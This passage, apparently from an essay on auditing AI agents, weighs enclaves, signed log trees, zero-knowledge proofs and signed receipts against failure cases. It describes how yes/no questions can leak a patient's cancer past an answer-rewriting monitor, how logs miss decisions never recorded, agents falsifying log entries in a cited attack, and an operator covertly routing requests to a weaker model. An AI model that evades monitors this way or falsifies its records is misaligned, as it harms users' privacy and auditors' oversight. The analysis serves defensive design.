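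The enclave hides the transcript from everyone outside, but people outside still see the answers. Duddu and He found that models can reveal sensitive parts of a document in their answers, so they trained theirs to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites answers containing protected details. They report that very little leaked. But someone free to ask anything could learn about Anna's cancer from a few yes-or-no questions, because a "yes" or "no" contains no protected detail for the monitor to rewrite. The parties would have to agree on a short list of questions in advance. They couldn't rely on differential privacy, because its noise would make an answer about one person unreliable.

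The model might also answer wrongly, and the auditor couldn't open the transcript to check. Anna could, because it is hers, but she would need to see the question and the answer and have a way to dispute them.

### A valid proof of a wrong decision

Suppose Dr Hale joined Anna's hospital last month, and the operator has not yet added his new address to its list of the hospital's addresses. Under Anna's settings, the assistant should now send him the report without asking, but the software blocks the email because his address isn't on the list.

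The operator could then produce flawless evidence. The record is in the signed tree, unchanged. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the recipient's address is not on the committed list and that the rule therefore gives "block". An enclave's attestation confirms that the agreed program ran. The block is still wrong, because the list is out of date. A short notice that the address was not on the hospital's list would let Anna find the mistake, but the evidence alone would not.

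The evidence also doesn't show that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system guarantees the integrity of recorded events but not that every event reaches the recorder. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. Chained records can show that nobody removed an entry after the software wrote it, but they can't reveal a decision the software never recorded. A tree would likewise have preserved the entries that agents falsified during the Hugging Face attack.

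*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish the encrypted receipt in a public log. If Tom's agent sent his phone number to a booking service, the receipt would show this even if the agent's own log didn't.

A blocked message never reaches a recipient, so nobody outside could sign for it. The operator could instead give Anna a signed receipt with each block notice. If an auditor later found no matching entry in the tree, her receipt would prove that the operator had left one out. This works only if the software tells her about the block, so it wouldn't help a user whose request the company had secretly passed to a weaker model.
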